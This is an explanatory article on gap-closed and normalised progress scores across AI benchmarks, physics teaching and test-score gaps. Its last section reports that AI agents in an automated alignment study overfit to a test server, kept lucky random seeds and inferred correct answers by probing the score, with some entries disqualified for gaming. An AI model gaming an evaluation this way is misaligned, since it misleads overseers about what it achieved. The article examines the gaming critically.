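# Gap-closed and other normalised progress scores when the maximum or the scale is unknown

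## What a gap-closed score is and what it assumes

A normalised progress score restates a raw result as a position between two marks. Researchers use such scores when the raw units mean little to outsiders, or when they want to compare results from different tasks. The most common kind is the gap-closed score, which is the share of the distance between the two marks that a result has covered. An example is "82% of the gap to the human record closed".

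Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to sort a large file, and the fastest program anyone has written for the job takes 60. An engineer gets the slow program down to 70 seconds. The gap was 40 seconds and the engineer removed 30 of them, so the gap-closed score is 30/40, or 75%. For any result s, the formula is

G = (s − b) / (c − b)

Here b is the baseline, the result that scores 0, and c is the ceiling, the result that scores 1, whether or not anything can reach or pass it. The distance c − b is the headroom. For the sorting program, G = (70 − 100)/(60 − 100) = −30/−40 = 0.75. The formula also works unchanged when lower numbers are better, because both differences change sign.

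G can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the engineer's changes slow the program to 110 seconds, it scores −0.25, and a version that runs in 50 seconds scores 1.25. Some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) record results below 0 as 0, or results above 1 as 1, which is called clipping. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, clips at both ends. Clipping at 0 can make a system that achieved nothing on average appear to have made progress. If one run scores −0.2 and another scores 0.2, their average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.1.

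The same formula has different names in different fields. Physics teachers call it normalised gain, alignment researchers call it performance gap recovered, and researchers who train programs to play Atari games call it the human-normalised score. Weather forecasters call it the skill score, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) defines as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring.

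### Differences, ratios and error reduction

Three other ways of reporting the engineer's result are easy to confuse with G.

A plain difference, such as 30 seconds saved, needs no ceiling, but readers can't tell from it whether 30 seconds is a lot. Wheatcroft still prefers plain differences for probability forecasts, because one standard accuracy score is naturally measured in bits of information and dividing the difference removes those units. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses a rescaled difference, which is the improvement over the baseline divided by the distance between the best and worst theoretically possible values. For accuracy those values are 1 and 0, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.05. The gap-closed score for the same rise would be 0.5, because it covers half the distance from 0.90 to perfect accuracy.

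A ratio to a reference, s/c, is G with b = 0. It therefore uses the zero of the scale as its baseline, and is only as sensible as that zero. In the video game Pong, for example, a player's score is points won minus points lost, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human tester. A player who wins as many points as it loses scores 0, so its ratio to the human score is also 0, even though it has covered 20.7 of the 35.3 points between random play and the human, or 59%. Bellemare, Veness, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, met a related problem when they divided scores by the average result of random play. Random play earns almost nothing in the game Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands.

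Ratios and gap-closed scores can differ greatly for the same work. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, reports both. Without tools, the AI model GPT-6 Astra produced constructions that averaged 92% of the quality of the reference constructions, but it closed 1.6% of the gap, measured logarithmically, between those references and the proven limits. The scores differ because an empty answer counts as 0 in the ratio, whereas even a construction that equals the reference counts as 0 in the gap-closed score.

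Error reduction is the special case of G in which the ceiling is a perfect score. If e₀ is the baseline's error and e the new error, a perfect result has error 0, and

G = (e − e₀) / (0 − e₀) = 1 − e/e₀

In Wheatcroft's example, a forecast's average miss falls from 4 to 3, so the score is (3 − 4)/(0 − 4) = 0.25, a reduction of a quarter.

### Types of scale

Whether any of these numbers means much depends on the scale used to measure them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard vocabulary in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without spoiling their use.

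On an ordinal scale, only the order of scores is meaningful. Mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which, and any relabelling that keeps the order (an order-preserving change) would work equally well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences are comparable but the zero is a convention. The only changes allowed are linear ones, which multiply every score by a positive constant and add a constant. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as long" has a meaning, and only the unit is arbitrary. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives AI examples of each. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory, a statistical model that infers ability from patterns of right and wrong answers, would be interval. Training time and energy use are measured on ratio scales.

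Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned the classification into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change that the scale permits. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius (37.8 and 43.3 °C), so "today was 10% hotter" fails the test. A statement about the ratio of two differences passes. If the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

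G is a ratio of differences, so it passes too. Replace every score x by kx + m, with k positive:

G′ = [(ks + m) − (kb + m)] / [(kc + m) − (kb + m)]

= k(s − b) / k(c − b)

= (s − b) / (c − b) = G

The constant m cancels in each difference, and k cancels in the ratio. A gap-closed score therefore needs an interval scale but not a true zero, which is an advantage over s/c.

The Celsius scale is a gap-closed score in percent, with water's freezing point as the baseline and its boiling point as the ceiling. A temperature of 68 °F gives (68 − 32)/(212 − 32) = 0.20, which is 20 °C. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses these as an example of familiar reference points that can define a scale. The two points fix only the ends of a thermometer's scale. Stevens noted that the equal steps between them come from equal volumes of expansion in the fluid. Many scores in education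 and AI have two reference points but nothing like the fluid to establish equal steps between them.

### Stretching the middle of the scale

Say a rater gives a baseline essay 2 out of 5, a revised essay 4 and a model essay 5. Then G = (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. If the rater only meant to rank the essays, the labels 2, 3 and 5 would work equally well, but they give G = (3 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. Labelling the revised essay 4.9 gives 97%, and other labels between 2 and 5 can give any G strictly between 0 and 1. So on an ordinal scale, a gap-closed score of 2/3 shows only that the revised essay ranks between the baseline and the model essay.

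Claims about which step was larger depend on the labels just as much. With labels 2, 4 and 5, most of the improvement happened between the baseline and the revised essay, but with 2, 3 and 5 most of it is still to come. If two essays are scored against the same pair of marks, the one with the higher G keeps the higher G under every order-preserving change of labels. *FML-bench* makes use of this by reporting a win rate next to its normalised improvement. Because the win rate counts only how often one agent beats another, stretching the scale cannot change it, but it also doesn't measure the size of a win.

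This trouble affects physical measurements as well as opinions and ratings. Seconds and runs per hour are both ratio scales, but they give different gap-closed scores. The sorting program's times of 100, 70 and 60 seconds correspond to 36, 51.4 and 60 runs per hour, so G is 75% in seconds but 15.4/24, or 64%, in runs per hour. The scores differ because converting time to speed keeps the order of results but is not a linear change. On logarithms of time, the natural choice for someone who thinks in percentage speed-ups, G is 70%. All three are correct, and using a physical unit does not settle which to report. Forecast errors have the same problem. If every miss shrinks from 4 to 3, absolute error falls by 25% and squared error by 44% (from 16 to 9). Wheatcroft therefore warns against comparing skill scores based on different measures of accuracy, even though they all have a maximum of 1.

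Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal data and often learn something by it. He thought outlawing the practice would probably do no good, but that the results are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. A rater may also know more than the order of the essays without knowing the distances between them. If the rater can say that the step from the baseline essay to the revised one was bigger than the step from there to the model essay, then G must lie above 1/2, which rules out half the range of possible values. Suppes and Zinnes point out that such comparisons of steps, made among 20 or more items, can fix the numbers almost as firmly as an interval scale does, provided the steps do not differ too wildly in size. With only three items, a wide range of values remains possible.

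### When a mark is wrong

The scale may be sound and the marks still wrong: somebody timed the starting program on a busy machine, or guessed at the best achievable result. Calculus gives the effect of a small error. Holding s and c fixed and differentiating with respect to the baseline,

dG/db = −(c − s)/(c − b)² = −(1 − G)/(c − b)

because (c − s)/(c − b) is the share of the gap still open, 1 − G. Holding s and b fixed and differentiating with respect to the ceiling,

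dG/dc = −(s − b)/(c − b)² = −G/(c − b)

These are the changes in G per unit of error in each mark. Low scores are more sensitive to errors in the baseline, and high scores to errors in the ceiling. At G = 10%, an error of 1% of the headroom moves the score by 0.9 percentage points if it is in the baseline and by 0.1 if it is in the ceiling. At 90% the two figures swap, and at 50% both are 0.5. A score of 82% is about four and a half times as sensitive to an error in the ceiling as to an equal error in the baseline (0.82/0.18).

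Larger errors follow the same pattern. If the best possible sorting time is really 50 seconds, the engineer has closed 30/50 of the gap, and the score falls from 75% to 60%. If the best possible time was right but the slow program really took 110 seconds, the engineer has closed 40/50 of the gap, and the score rises to 80%. Each error is ten seconds, but the first changes the score by 15 percentage points, three times as much as the second.

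Both formulas have the headroom in the denominator, so when the headroom is small, small differences change the score a lot. If the slow program had started at 64 seconds and finished at 61, its score would also be 75%. A two-second error in the ceiling (58 instead of 60) would then lower the score to 3/6, or 50%. In the original example, which has 40 seconds of headroom, the same error would lower the score by less than four percentage points.

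Random error in a mark can also bias the score. Wheatcroft compares two equally good forecasting systems, whose errors follow the same normal distribution, using one as the baseline. The true skill score is 0, but with squared error as the measure, the expected score from N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. The bias arises because the score is divided by the baseline's error. When the baseline system has a lucky run, that error is small, and dividing by it turns a modest shortfall into a large negative score. The plain difference between the two systems' errors has no such bias.

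### Kinds of ceiling

The baseline is usually something a researcher can run: the starting program, a random player, an untrained model. Even so it takes some thought. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, note that on a test with two equally common answers, guessing earns 50%, so 0% correct is the wrong place to start counting. The ceiling is harder, because often nobody has ever seen it. In practice it comes from one of these places:

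- A perfect score, such as 100% correct or zero error. It is easy to state, but it may be out of reach. Ott and colleagues give the example of wrong answers in a test's own answer key, which can keep even the best possible model below 100%. If such mistakes cap a two-answer test at 95%, a model that gets 80% right has closed 30/45 of the attainable gap, or 67%, where the nominal ceiling gives 60%.

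- A level that somebody measured by experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzles, rests on tests of ten members of the public per puzzle environment. Its human mark for each level is the number of actions that the upper-median performer needed, for example the third-best of four or five who finished. A measured mark can sit far below what is possible: according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), human world records have a median of about 4,400% on the scale where the usual human tester defines 100%.

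- The best result on record. The AI company Prime Intellect scores AI agents on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600 as the ceiling. Anyone who beats the record scores above 1, and if the organisers then adopt the new record as the ceiling, every older score shrinks.

- An estimate of what is attainable. Cole and colleagues take eight of their 26 ceilings from a model or a reference solution, and they warn that some of the benchmark's ceilings may be out of reach while others may be exceeded.

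- A proven bound. No valid result can pass it, but it may lie a long way above anything that exists. For one of Zhang's problems the proven limit is 11.6 times the size of the best published construction.

- Agreement among raters. Where human judgement is the standard, researchers can ask how well one person's judgements predict another's and treat that level as 1.

- No ceiling at all, as with ratings and indexes that can rise indefinitely. One workaround is to let the competitors supply the marks, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1. Bellemare and colleagues tried this and saw the weakness in the game Venture, where one program earned a perfect 1.0 although none of the programs came anywhere near a human player.

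*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says that for measurement to be meaningful, a benchmark must specify which real-world quantity its scores represent and whether differences between scores allow comparisons across models, benchmarks or time. For a gap-closed score, this means specifying what counts as 0, what counts as 1, and which changes of scale would leave the score unchanged. For the sorting program, 0 is the original 100 seconds, 1 is the 60-second record, and only linear changes of scale would leave the score unchanged.

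## School tests: normalised gain and the closing of achievement gaps

Education researchers used gap-closed scores long before AI researchers did. Frank Gery proposed one in 1972 for comparing teaching methods, as Bao recounts in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (2006), and the physicist Richard Hake later made it the standard measure in physics teaching. This measure, the normalised gain, takes a class's average score on a test before the course as the baseline and 100% correct as the ceiling:

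g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

### Hake's survey

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students took a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion (the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor) before and after the course. The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and set-piece lab work, had an average normalised gain of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.04). The other 48 courses, in which students worked through the ideas in discussion with immediate feedback, averaged 0.48 (standard deviation 0.14). Every traditional course fell below 0.3, and no course of either kind reached 0.7.

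The sample was not random, because Hake asked for data at talks and on mailing lists and expected teachers with high gains to be more willing to send them. The survey therefore shows that interactive courses can do much better than traditional ones, but not how well a typical interactive course does. Comparisons within one institution also found higher gains in interactive courses, such as 0.56 against 0.27 at Harvard and 0.42 against 0.18 at Ohio State. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff et al., 2016), which combined results from 50,000 students, likewise found higher gains in interactive courses.

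Hake's pretest averages are open to a stronger objection, because only about half of his gains were calculated from students who took both tests (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen 2016, *Normalized gain*). In the other courses, the pretest average may include students who later dropped out. If the weakest students leave, the class average rises even if nobody learns anything.

### Why divide by the room left?

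Hake wanted to compare classes whose average pretest scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Classes that started high tended to have higher posttest scores (the correlation with the pretest score was +0.55), while classes that started low tended to gain more points (−0.49) because they had more room to improve. The normalised gain was almost uncorrelated with the pretest score (+0.02), and Hake inferred that it allowed a consistent comparison.

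A simple model of learning would produce this result. Suppose that each week students master a fixed share r of whatever they don't yet know. If they start with a share u of the material unknown, then u(1 − r)ⁿ is still unknown after n weeks, and

g = [u − u(1 − r)ⁿ] / u = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The starting point u cancels. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (Bao, 2007) develops a probabilistic model of learning to explain this. But if students instead learn a fixed amount regardless of what they knew before, g is higher for those who started high. A ten-point gain gives a g of 0.125 for a class that began at 20% and 0.5 for one that began at 80%.

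Later data fit Hake's inference less well. Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found a positive correlation between pretest scores and normalised gains at three of four universities. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined 89 science and mathematics courses with 4,551 students. A course's average pretest score had a correlation of 0.43 with its normalised gain, but only 0.11 with the plain points gained. By Hake's own criterion, the plain difference was therefore the better measure in these courses.

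Nissen and colleagues recommend Cohen's d instead, which divides the points gained by the standard deviation of students' scores. The choice affects conclusions about fairness. They compared men and women in 43 courses and found that the normalised gain was larger for men in 33, while d was larger for men in 22. Men started with the higher average in 41 of the 43 courses.

Coletta and Steinert replied in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (2020) that the apparent bias comes from a variable left out of the analysis. Students who reason well may both start higher and learn faster, in which case classes with high pretest scores would have high gains even under a perfect measure of learning. Some evidence supports this. Earlier work by Coletta, Phillips and Steinert found correlations of 0.57 and 0.46 between students' normalised gains and their scores on the SAT, a US college admissions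 test. According to McKagan and colleagues, the 50,000-student synthesis found no correlation between pretest scores and gains.

A correlation with the pretest can't settle this dispute, because nobody has an independent measure of how much the students learned. Cohen's d can't settle it either, because it depends on how widely scores vary within a class. The same 15-point gain gives d = 1 if the standard deviation is 15 points, but d = 1.5 if it is 10. Both sides agree that a difference in g between two courses may come from the students rather than the teaching. Coletta and Steinert would keep g but report a measure of the students' ability next to it.

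In *Beyond normalized gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) studied 4,409 students over nine years of one university's mechanics course. Better-prepared students tended to enrol in spring, and both g and d were higher in spring than in autumn. They suggest publishing the average posttest score for each pretest score, so that readers can predict how a class with different preparation would have done. This requires reporting a curve rather than a single number like g.

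### Two ways to average

Researchers who use the same formula can get different results from the same class, because some apply it to the class averages, as Hake did, and others calculate a gain for each student and average the gains. McKagan and colleagues report that most studies don't specify which method they used, and that some give the formula for class averages but calculate the average of the students' gains.

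Write student k's pretest and posttest scores as fractions, x and y, so that the student's gain is g_k = (y_k − x_k)/(1 − x_k). The gain of the class average is then

g = Σ(y_k − x_k) / Σ(1 − x_k) = Σ(1 − x_k)g_k / Σ(1 − x_k)

The gain of the class average is a weighted average of the students' gains, with each student weighted by how far below the maximum they started. Averaging the gains directly gives every student equal weight. Suppose one student rises from 20% to 60% and another stays at 80%. Their gains are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, but the class average rises from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.4. If the first student stays at 20% and the second rises from 80% to 90%, the students' gains again average 0.25, but the gain of the class average is only 0.1.

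Hake found that the average of students' normalised gains usually differs by less than 5% from the gain calculated from class averages, in classes of more than 20 students. In one class of 105, however, Bao got 0.364 by averaging students' gains and 0.435 from the class averages. Bao argues that a lower result from averaging students' gains suggests that students with low pretest scores improved by more points than the others.

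Luck on the pretest also affects the two methods differently. Say two students both know 60% of the material before the course and 80% after it, so each has a true gain of 0.5. On the pretest, one is lucky and scores 70%, and the other is unlucky and scores 50%. If both score 80% on the posttest, their measured gains are 10/30 and 30/50, which average 0.47. The class averages are still 60% and 80%, which give the correct gain of 0.5. The student with the lower pretest score also seems to have learned more, although both learned the same amount. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) analyse this effect and defend the measure in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used to analyze concept inventories*. The effect doesn't explain the positive correlation that Nissen and colleagues found, because luck makes the correlation more negative and mostly cancels out in class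 averages.

Normalised gain can exaggerate a drop in score. A student who goes from 95% to 90% has a gain of −1, which cancels two classmates' gains of 0.5. Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, therefore divide a loss by the largest possible loss, which turns the −1 into −5/95, or about −0.05. However, equal and opposite changes in score don't always cancel under this measure. If one student drops from 95% to 90% and another rises from 90% to 95%, their average score stays the same, but their average normalised change is about +0.22.

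An average gain does not show which students made the progress. In *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, Zu (2026) ranks students by pretest score and plots how much of the total gain came from the lowest tenth, the lowest fifth and so on. Two classes with the same average gain can have very different curves.

### Did the US reading gap grow?

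All of these measures treat equal numbers of correct answers as equal amounts of knowledge. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang dropped that assumption in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) and re-examined an influential finding about American schools. Fryer and Levitt had reported in *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade* that Black children fall behind by about 0.10 standard deviations in each of their first four years at school.

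Bond and Lang begin with a test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. Of two Black children, one has no skills and the other has two. Of two white children, one has one skill and the other has two. A year later every child has learned one more. The white average is at first ahead by half the value of skill 1, the only skill on which the groups differ, and a year later by half the value of skill 2. If the two skills are worth the same, the gap hasn't changed. But the test results don't determine what each skill is worth, so if skill 1 is reciting the alphabet and skill 2 is recognising letters, someone could reasonably value the second more highly and conclude that the gap grew.

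Bond and Lang then used two large surveys. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study provided reading scores for 11,414 children who started kindergarten in 1998. The other survey, which follows the children of women in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, provided Peabody reading comprehension scores for about 2,800 children in each grade. They measured the gap as the difference between the white and Black averages, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade.

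To find out how much the results depend on the scale, they searched for order-preserving changes of scale (sixth-degree polynomials) that made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. Because such extremes may be unrealistic, they also looked for the scale on which an early test best predicted a later one. The table gives the results. In the last column, 0 is the kindergarten gap and 1 is no gap, so a negative number means the gap widened.

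| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Childhood, published scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | −88% |
| Early Childhood, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | −11% |
| Early Childhood, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | −582% |
| Early Childhood, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | −55% |
| Peabody, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | −144% |
| Peabody, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | 75% |
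| Peabody, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | −1,160% |
| Peabody, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | 21% |

The same children's answers on the Peabody test are consistent with the gap either more than doubling or closing by three-quarters. The −1,160% figure deserves little attention, because it starts from a kindergarten gap barely larger than the gap's own standard error of 0.04.

The extreme scales look odd because they have long stretches where differences in score hardly count, separated by sudden jumps. Bond and Lang don't think this rules them out, since early reading may consist of a few big steps, and the most common Peabody score in kindergarten is the highest a child can get without going on to the comprehension questions. The best-prediction scale gives more reason to doubt the published one. It raised the correlation between the Peabody test and a vocabulary test taken at age three only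 from 0.32 to 0.35, yet it turned a growing gap into a slightly shrinking one. But about 18% of third graders scored above every kindergartner, so the kindergarten data are little help in deciding how to space the top of the scale.

Some results were more robust. In the Early Childhood data, the best-prediction scale still shows the gap growing by 0.26 standard deviations, all of it after first grade. On every scale Bond and Lang tried with these data, a few facts about family background accounted for the whole gap at the start of kindergarten.

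### Why the published scale doesn't settle it

The spacing of a published score depends on people's choices, just as that of a computer-generated alternative does, although the published score looks more authoritative. The Early Childhood score estimates how many questions a child would have answered correctly on the complete test. If the test's designers had included more questions about recognising letters, differences among beginners would have counted for more. Koretz and Kim (2007), in *Changes in the Black-White test score gap in the elementary school grades*, also warn researchers who use these data that aspects of the test's design may influence the results.

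Bond and Lang estimated how much of the gap's growth comes from the spacing of scores alone. They kept each child's rank fixed and changed only the distances between ranks, from those of the kindergarten test to those of the third-grade test. The gap grew by 0.09 standard deviations with the kindergarten ranks and by 0.13 with the third-grade ranks, compared with 0.35 in the published scores.

Dividing the gap by its largest possible value doesn't remove the dependence on scale. If all the lowest scores had gone to Black children and all the highest to white children, the gap on the published scale would have been 1.49 standard deviations in kindergarten and 2.23 in third grade. The actual gap rose from 27% to 33% of this maximum. But normalising reversed the results on the two scales chosen to make the gap grow most and least. The share fell from 46% to 35% on the first and rose from 24%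 to 53% on the second.

Some researchers argue that modern test scoring solves the problem. The strongest candidate is the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, which gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. If p is the student's chance of answering correctly, then

ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ − b

When two students face the same question, b cancels, so their log-odds of success differ by θ₁ − θ₂ however hard the question is. A one-point difference in ability therefore means the same everywhere on the scale, as an interval scale requires. The argument holds only if every question separates strong students from weak ones equally well. Bond and Lang cite a study of the same gap by Sean Reardon, who concluded that the test he used didn't meet this condition.

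Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, raised a deeper objection in 1975. Any order-preserving change of the ability scale fits the answers equally well, provided that the formula changes to match. Let φ = e^θ and β = e^b. The Rasch model becomes

p = φ / (φ + β)

and makes exactly the same predictions. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times the first. A defender can reply that log-odds are the natural unit for this purpose. That is a reason for choosing the scale, but the students' answers alone don't require it.

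The choice of scale matters for Hake's measure as well. A student who goes from 20% to 60% and one who goes from 60% to 80% both have a normalised gain of 0.5. If all the questions are equally hard, the first student gains 1.79 units on the Rasch scale and the second gains 0.98. A perfect score corresponds to infinite ability on that scale, so there is no maximum to use in Hake's formula.

Another, more practical defence is that unequal steps rarely do much damage. Bond and Lang quote Thorndike, an eminent figure in educational testing, who in 1966 accepted this defence for rough studies of how two variables are related but considered the problem much more serious for changes in scores.

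### Ranks and later outcomes

One remedy is to use only the order of the scores. For each possible score, a researcher finds the percentage of Black students and the percentage of white students who scored no higher, and plots one against the other. Changing the scale does not alter this curve as long as the scores stay in the same order. Andrew Ho and Edward Haertel used measures of this kind in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps* (2006), and Ho extended the approach in 2009. A common summary of the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen white student outscores a randomly chosen Black student, counting ties as half.

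Ranks ignore distances between scores, which may matter. In the example of the three skills, this chance is 62.5% in both years, so the gap appears unchanged whatever the skills are worth. In a variation by Bond and Lang, the weaker Black child learns nothing during the year, while the other three children each learn a skill. The chance is still 62.5%, and every other measure based on the curve is also unchanged, although one child has fallen a whole skill further behind. Ranks alone also may not determine which group has the higher average. If one group has more of both the very low and the very high scores, the answer depends on the scale.

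The other remedy is to replace each score with a quantity in units people already understand. *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, a companion paper by Bond and Lang, converts each test score into the average amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. Without correction for test error, the gap grows rapidly in the early years. But random error in a test weakens its link with later schooling and makes the gap look too small. After correction, the gap is large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. This result is very different from Fryer and Levitt's, but it describes how much schooling the difference in scores predicts rather than how much more one group can read.

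Anchoring is slow because researchers must wait for the children to grow up, and the results describe the link between scores and schooling for that generation. Researchers must also still choose a scale, but for the outcome instead of the test. Suppose that three test scores predict yearly earnings of $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000. The second step is twice as large as the first in dollars, but the steps are equal in logarithms, where each doubling counts the same. Bond and Lang point out that choosing between wages and log wages is essentially a judgement about welfare, in this case about whether an extra $20,000 matters more to someone who is poor.

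## Automated alignment research: a measured ceiling and an assumed one

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published two studies of whether AI agents, which plan and run experiments on their own, can do research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). One study measured its ceiling by training a model under ideal conditions and seeing how well it did. The other assumed a ceiling without checking that it could be reached, as a school test does with full marks.

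### Performance gap recovered

The study with the measured ceiling used a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could yet run that experiment directly, so they put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps:

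1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small teacher model gets 60% right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies its teacher scores 0.

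On 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Better training methods helped on some tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, reinforcing the student's own confident answers during training raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

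### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

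Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed methods, ran the training, and shared results and code with one another. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. After five more days, in which the agents worked a combined 800 hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

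The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging solutions to math and coding problems, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 for math but only 0.47 for coding, about twice the human-tuned methods' score on coding. The second method scored 0.75 for math but lowered performance on coding.

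A trial on the much larger model Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. They also report the gain in points rather than as a PGR, so readers can't compare it with the other results. Half a point would be 5% of a ten-point gap but 50% of a one-point gap.

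Even on the original task, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents chose between methods using test-set scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the one with the best PGR and used it to train the next generation.

Agents also worked out correct answers from the score itself. If a test has N questions, changing one wrong prediction to a right one raises PGR by 1/N divided by the headroom. On a test of 2,000 questions with 20 points of headroom, that is 0.0025. An agent can therefore change one prediction, see whether PGR goes up or down, and learn the answer to that question. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

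Burns and colleagues had already measured how much access to the correct answers can raise PGR. When they stopped each student's training at its best test score, PGR was about 5 percentage points higher on chatbot preferences and 15 points higher on the language tasks than when they trained to the end. They called this cheating and used it only for analysis.

### A ceiling that depends on training

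The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reached when one particular procedure trained it on correct answers, although Anthropic's summary describes a PGR of 1 as the best that the strong model could possibly do. A better procedure would raise the ceiling and lower every PGR measured against it. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling model 80% and the student 79.4%. The student's PGR is then 19.4/20, or 0.97. If a more careful training run on the correct answers reached 84%, the same student would have a PGR of 19.4/24, or 0.81.

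A student can also score above the ceiling, which gives a PGR above 1. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) allows for this in a score of the same form. The ceiling there is the strong model's performance after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a student trained instead on a weaker model's written reasoning may exceed it.

One reason is that a method may include improvements unrelated to the weak teacher. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 training runs. Combining models usually raises accuracy, so a fair ceiling for this method would also combine 16 models, each trained on correct answers.

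Burns and colleagues followed this principle when they gave student models extra training in predicting the text of conversations. This training also helped models trained on correct answers, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling model too. PGR still improved by roughly 10–20%, and they could now attribute that gain to better learning from the weak teacher.

### Noise in three measured scores

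A measured ceiling has random error, and so do the weak score and the student's score. Suppose each has a standard error σ (the typical size of its random error) and the three errors are independent. The sensitivity formulas from the first section then give

SE(G) ≈ (σ / headroom) × √[1 + (1 − G)² + G²]

The three terms under the root come from the student, the weak model and the ceiling model. At G = 0.5, the root is √1.5, or about 1.22. If σ is 1 point and the gap is 10 points, the standard error of G is about 0.12. If the gap is 3 points, the standard error is about 0.41, so a measured PGR of 0.5 is compatible with both no improvement and full recovery.

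The formula is only approximate for a gap that small. The measured gap has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, so the weak model would score higher than the ceiling model in about one experiment in 60. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) classes PGR as invalid when this happens.

Published error bars may include only part of this noise. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 for one student and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Given the ceiling of 0.898, these figures imply that the weak score is about 0.212 below the ceiling. Since 0.009/0.212 is 0.042, the error bar on PGR seems to leave out any error in the weak score and the ceiling. If each of them also had an error of 0.009, the result would be 0.421 ± 0.052.

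Researchers can reduce the noise by testing all three models on the same questions, because an unusually easy set of questions then raises all three scores. The formula above then overstates the error, which researchers can estimate better by redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating PGR each time.

Reporting the three accuracies alongside PGR also helps readers see how large the gap was. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on plain accuracy because the differences in PGR between its weak models were not informative.

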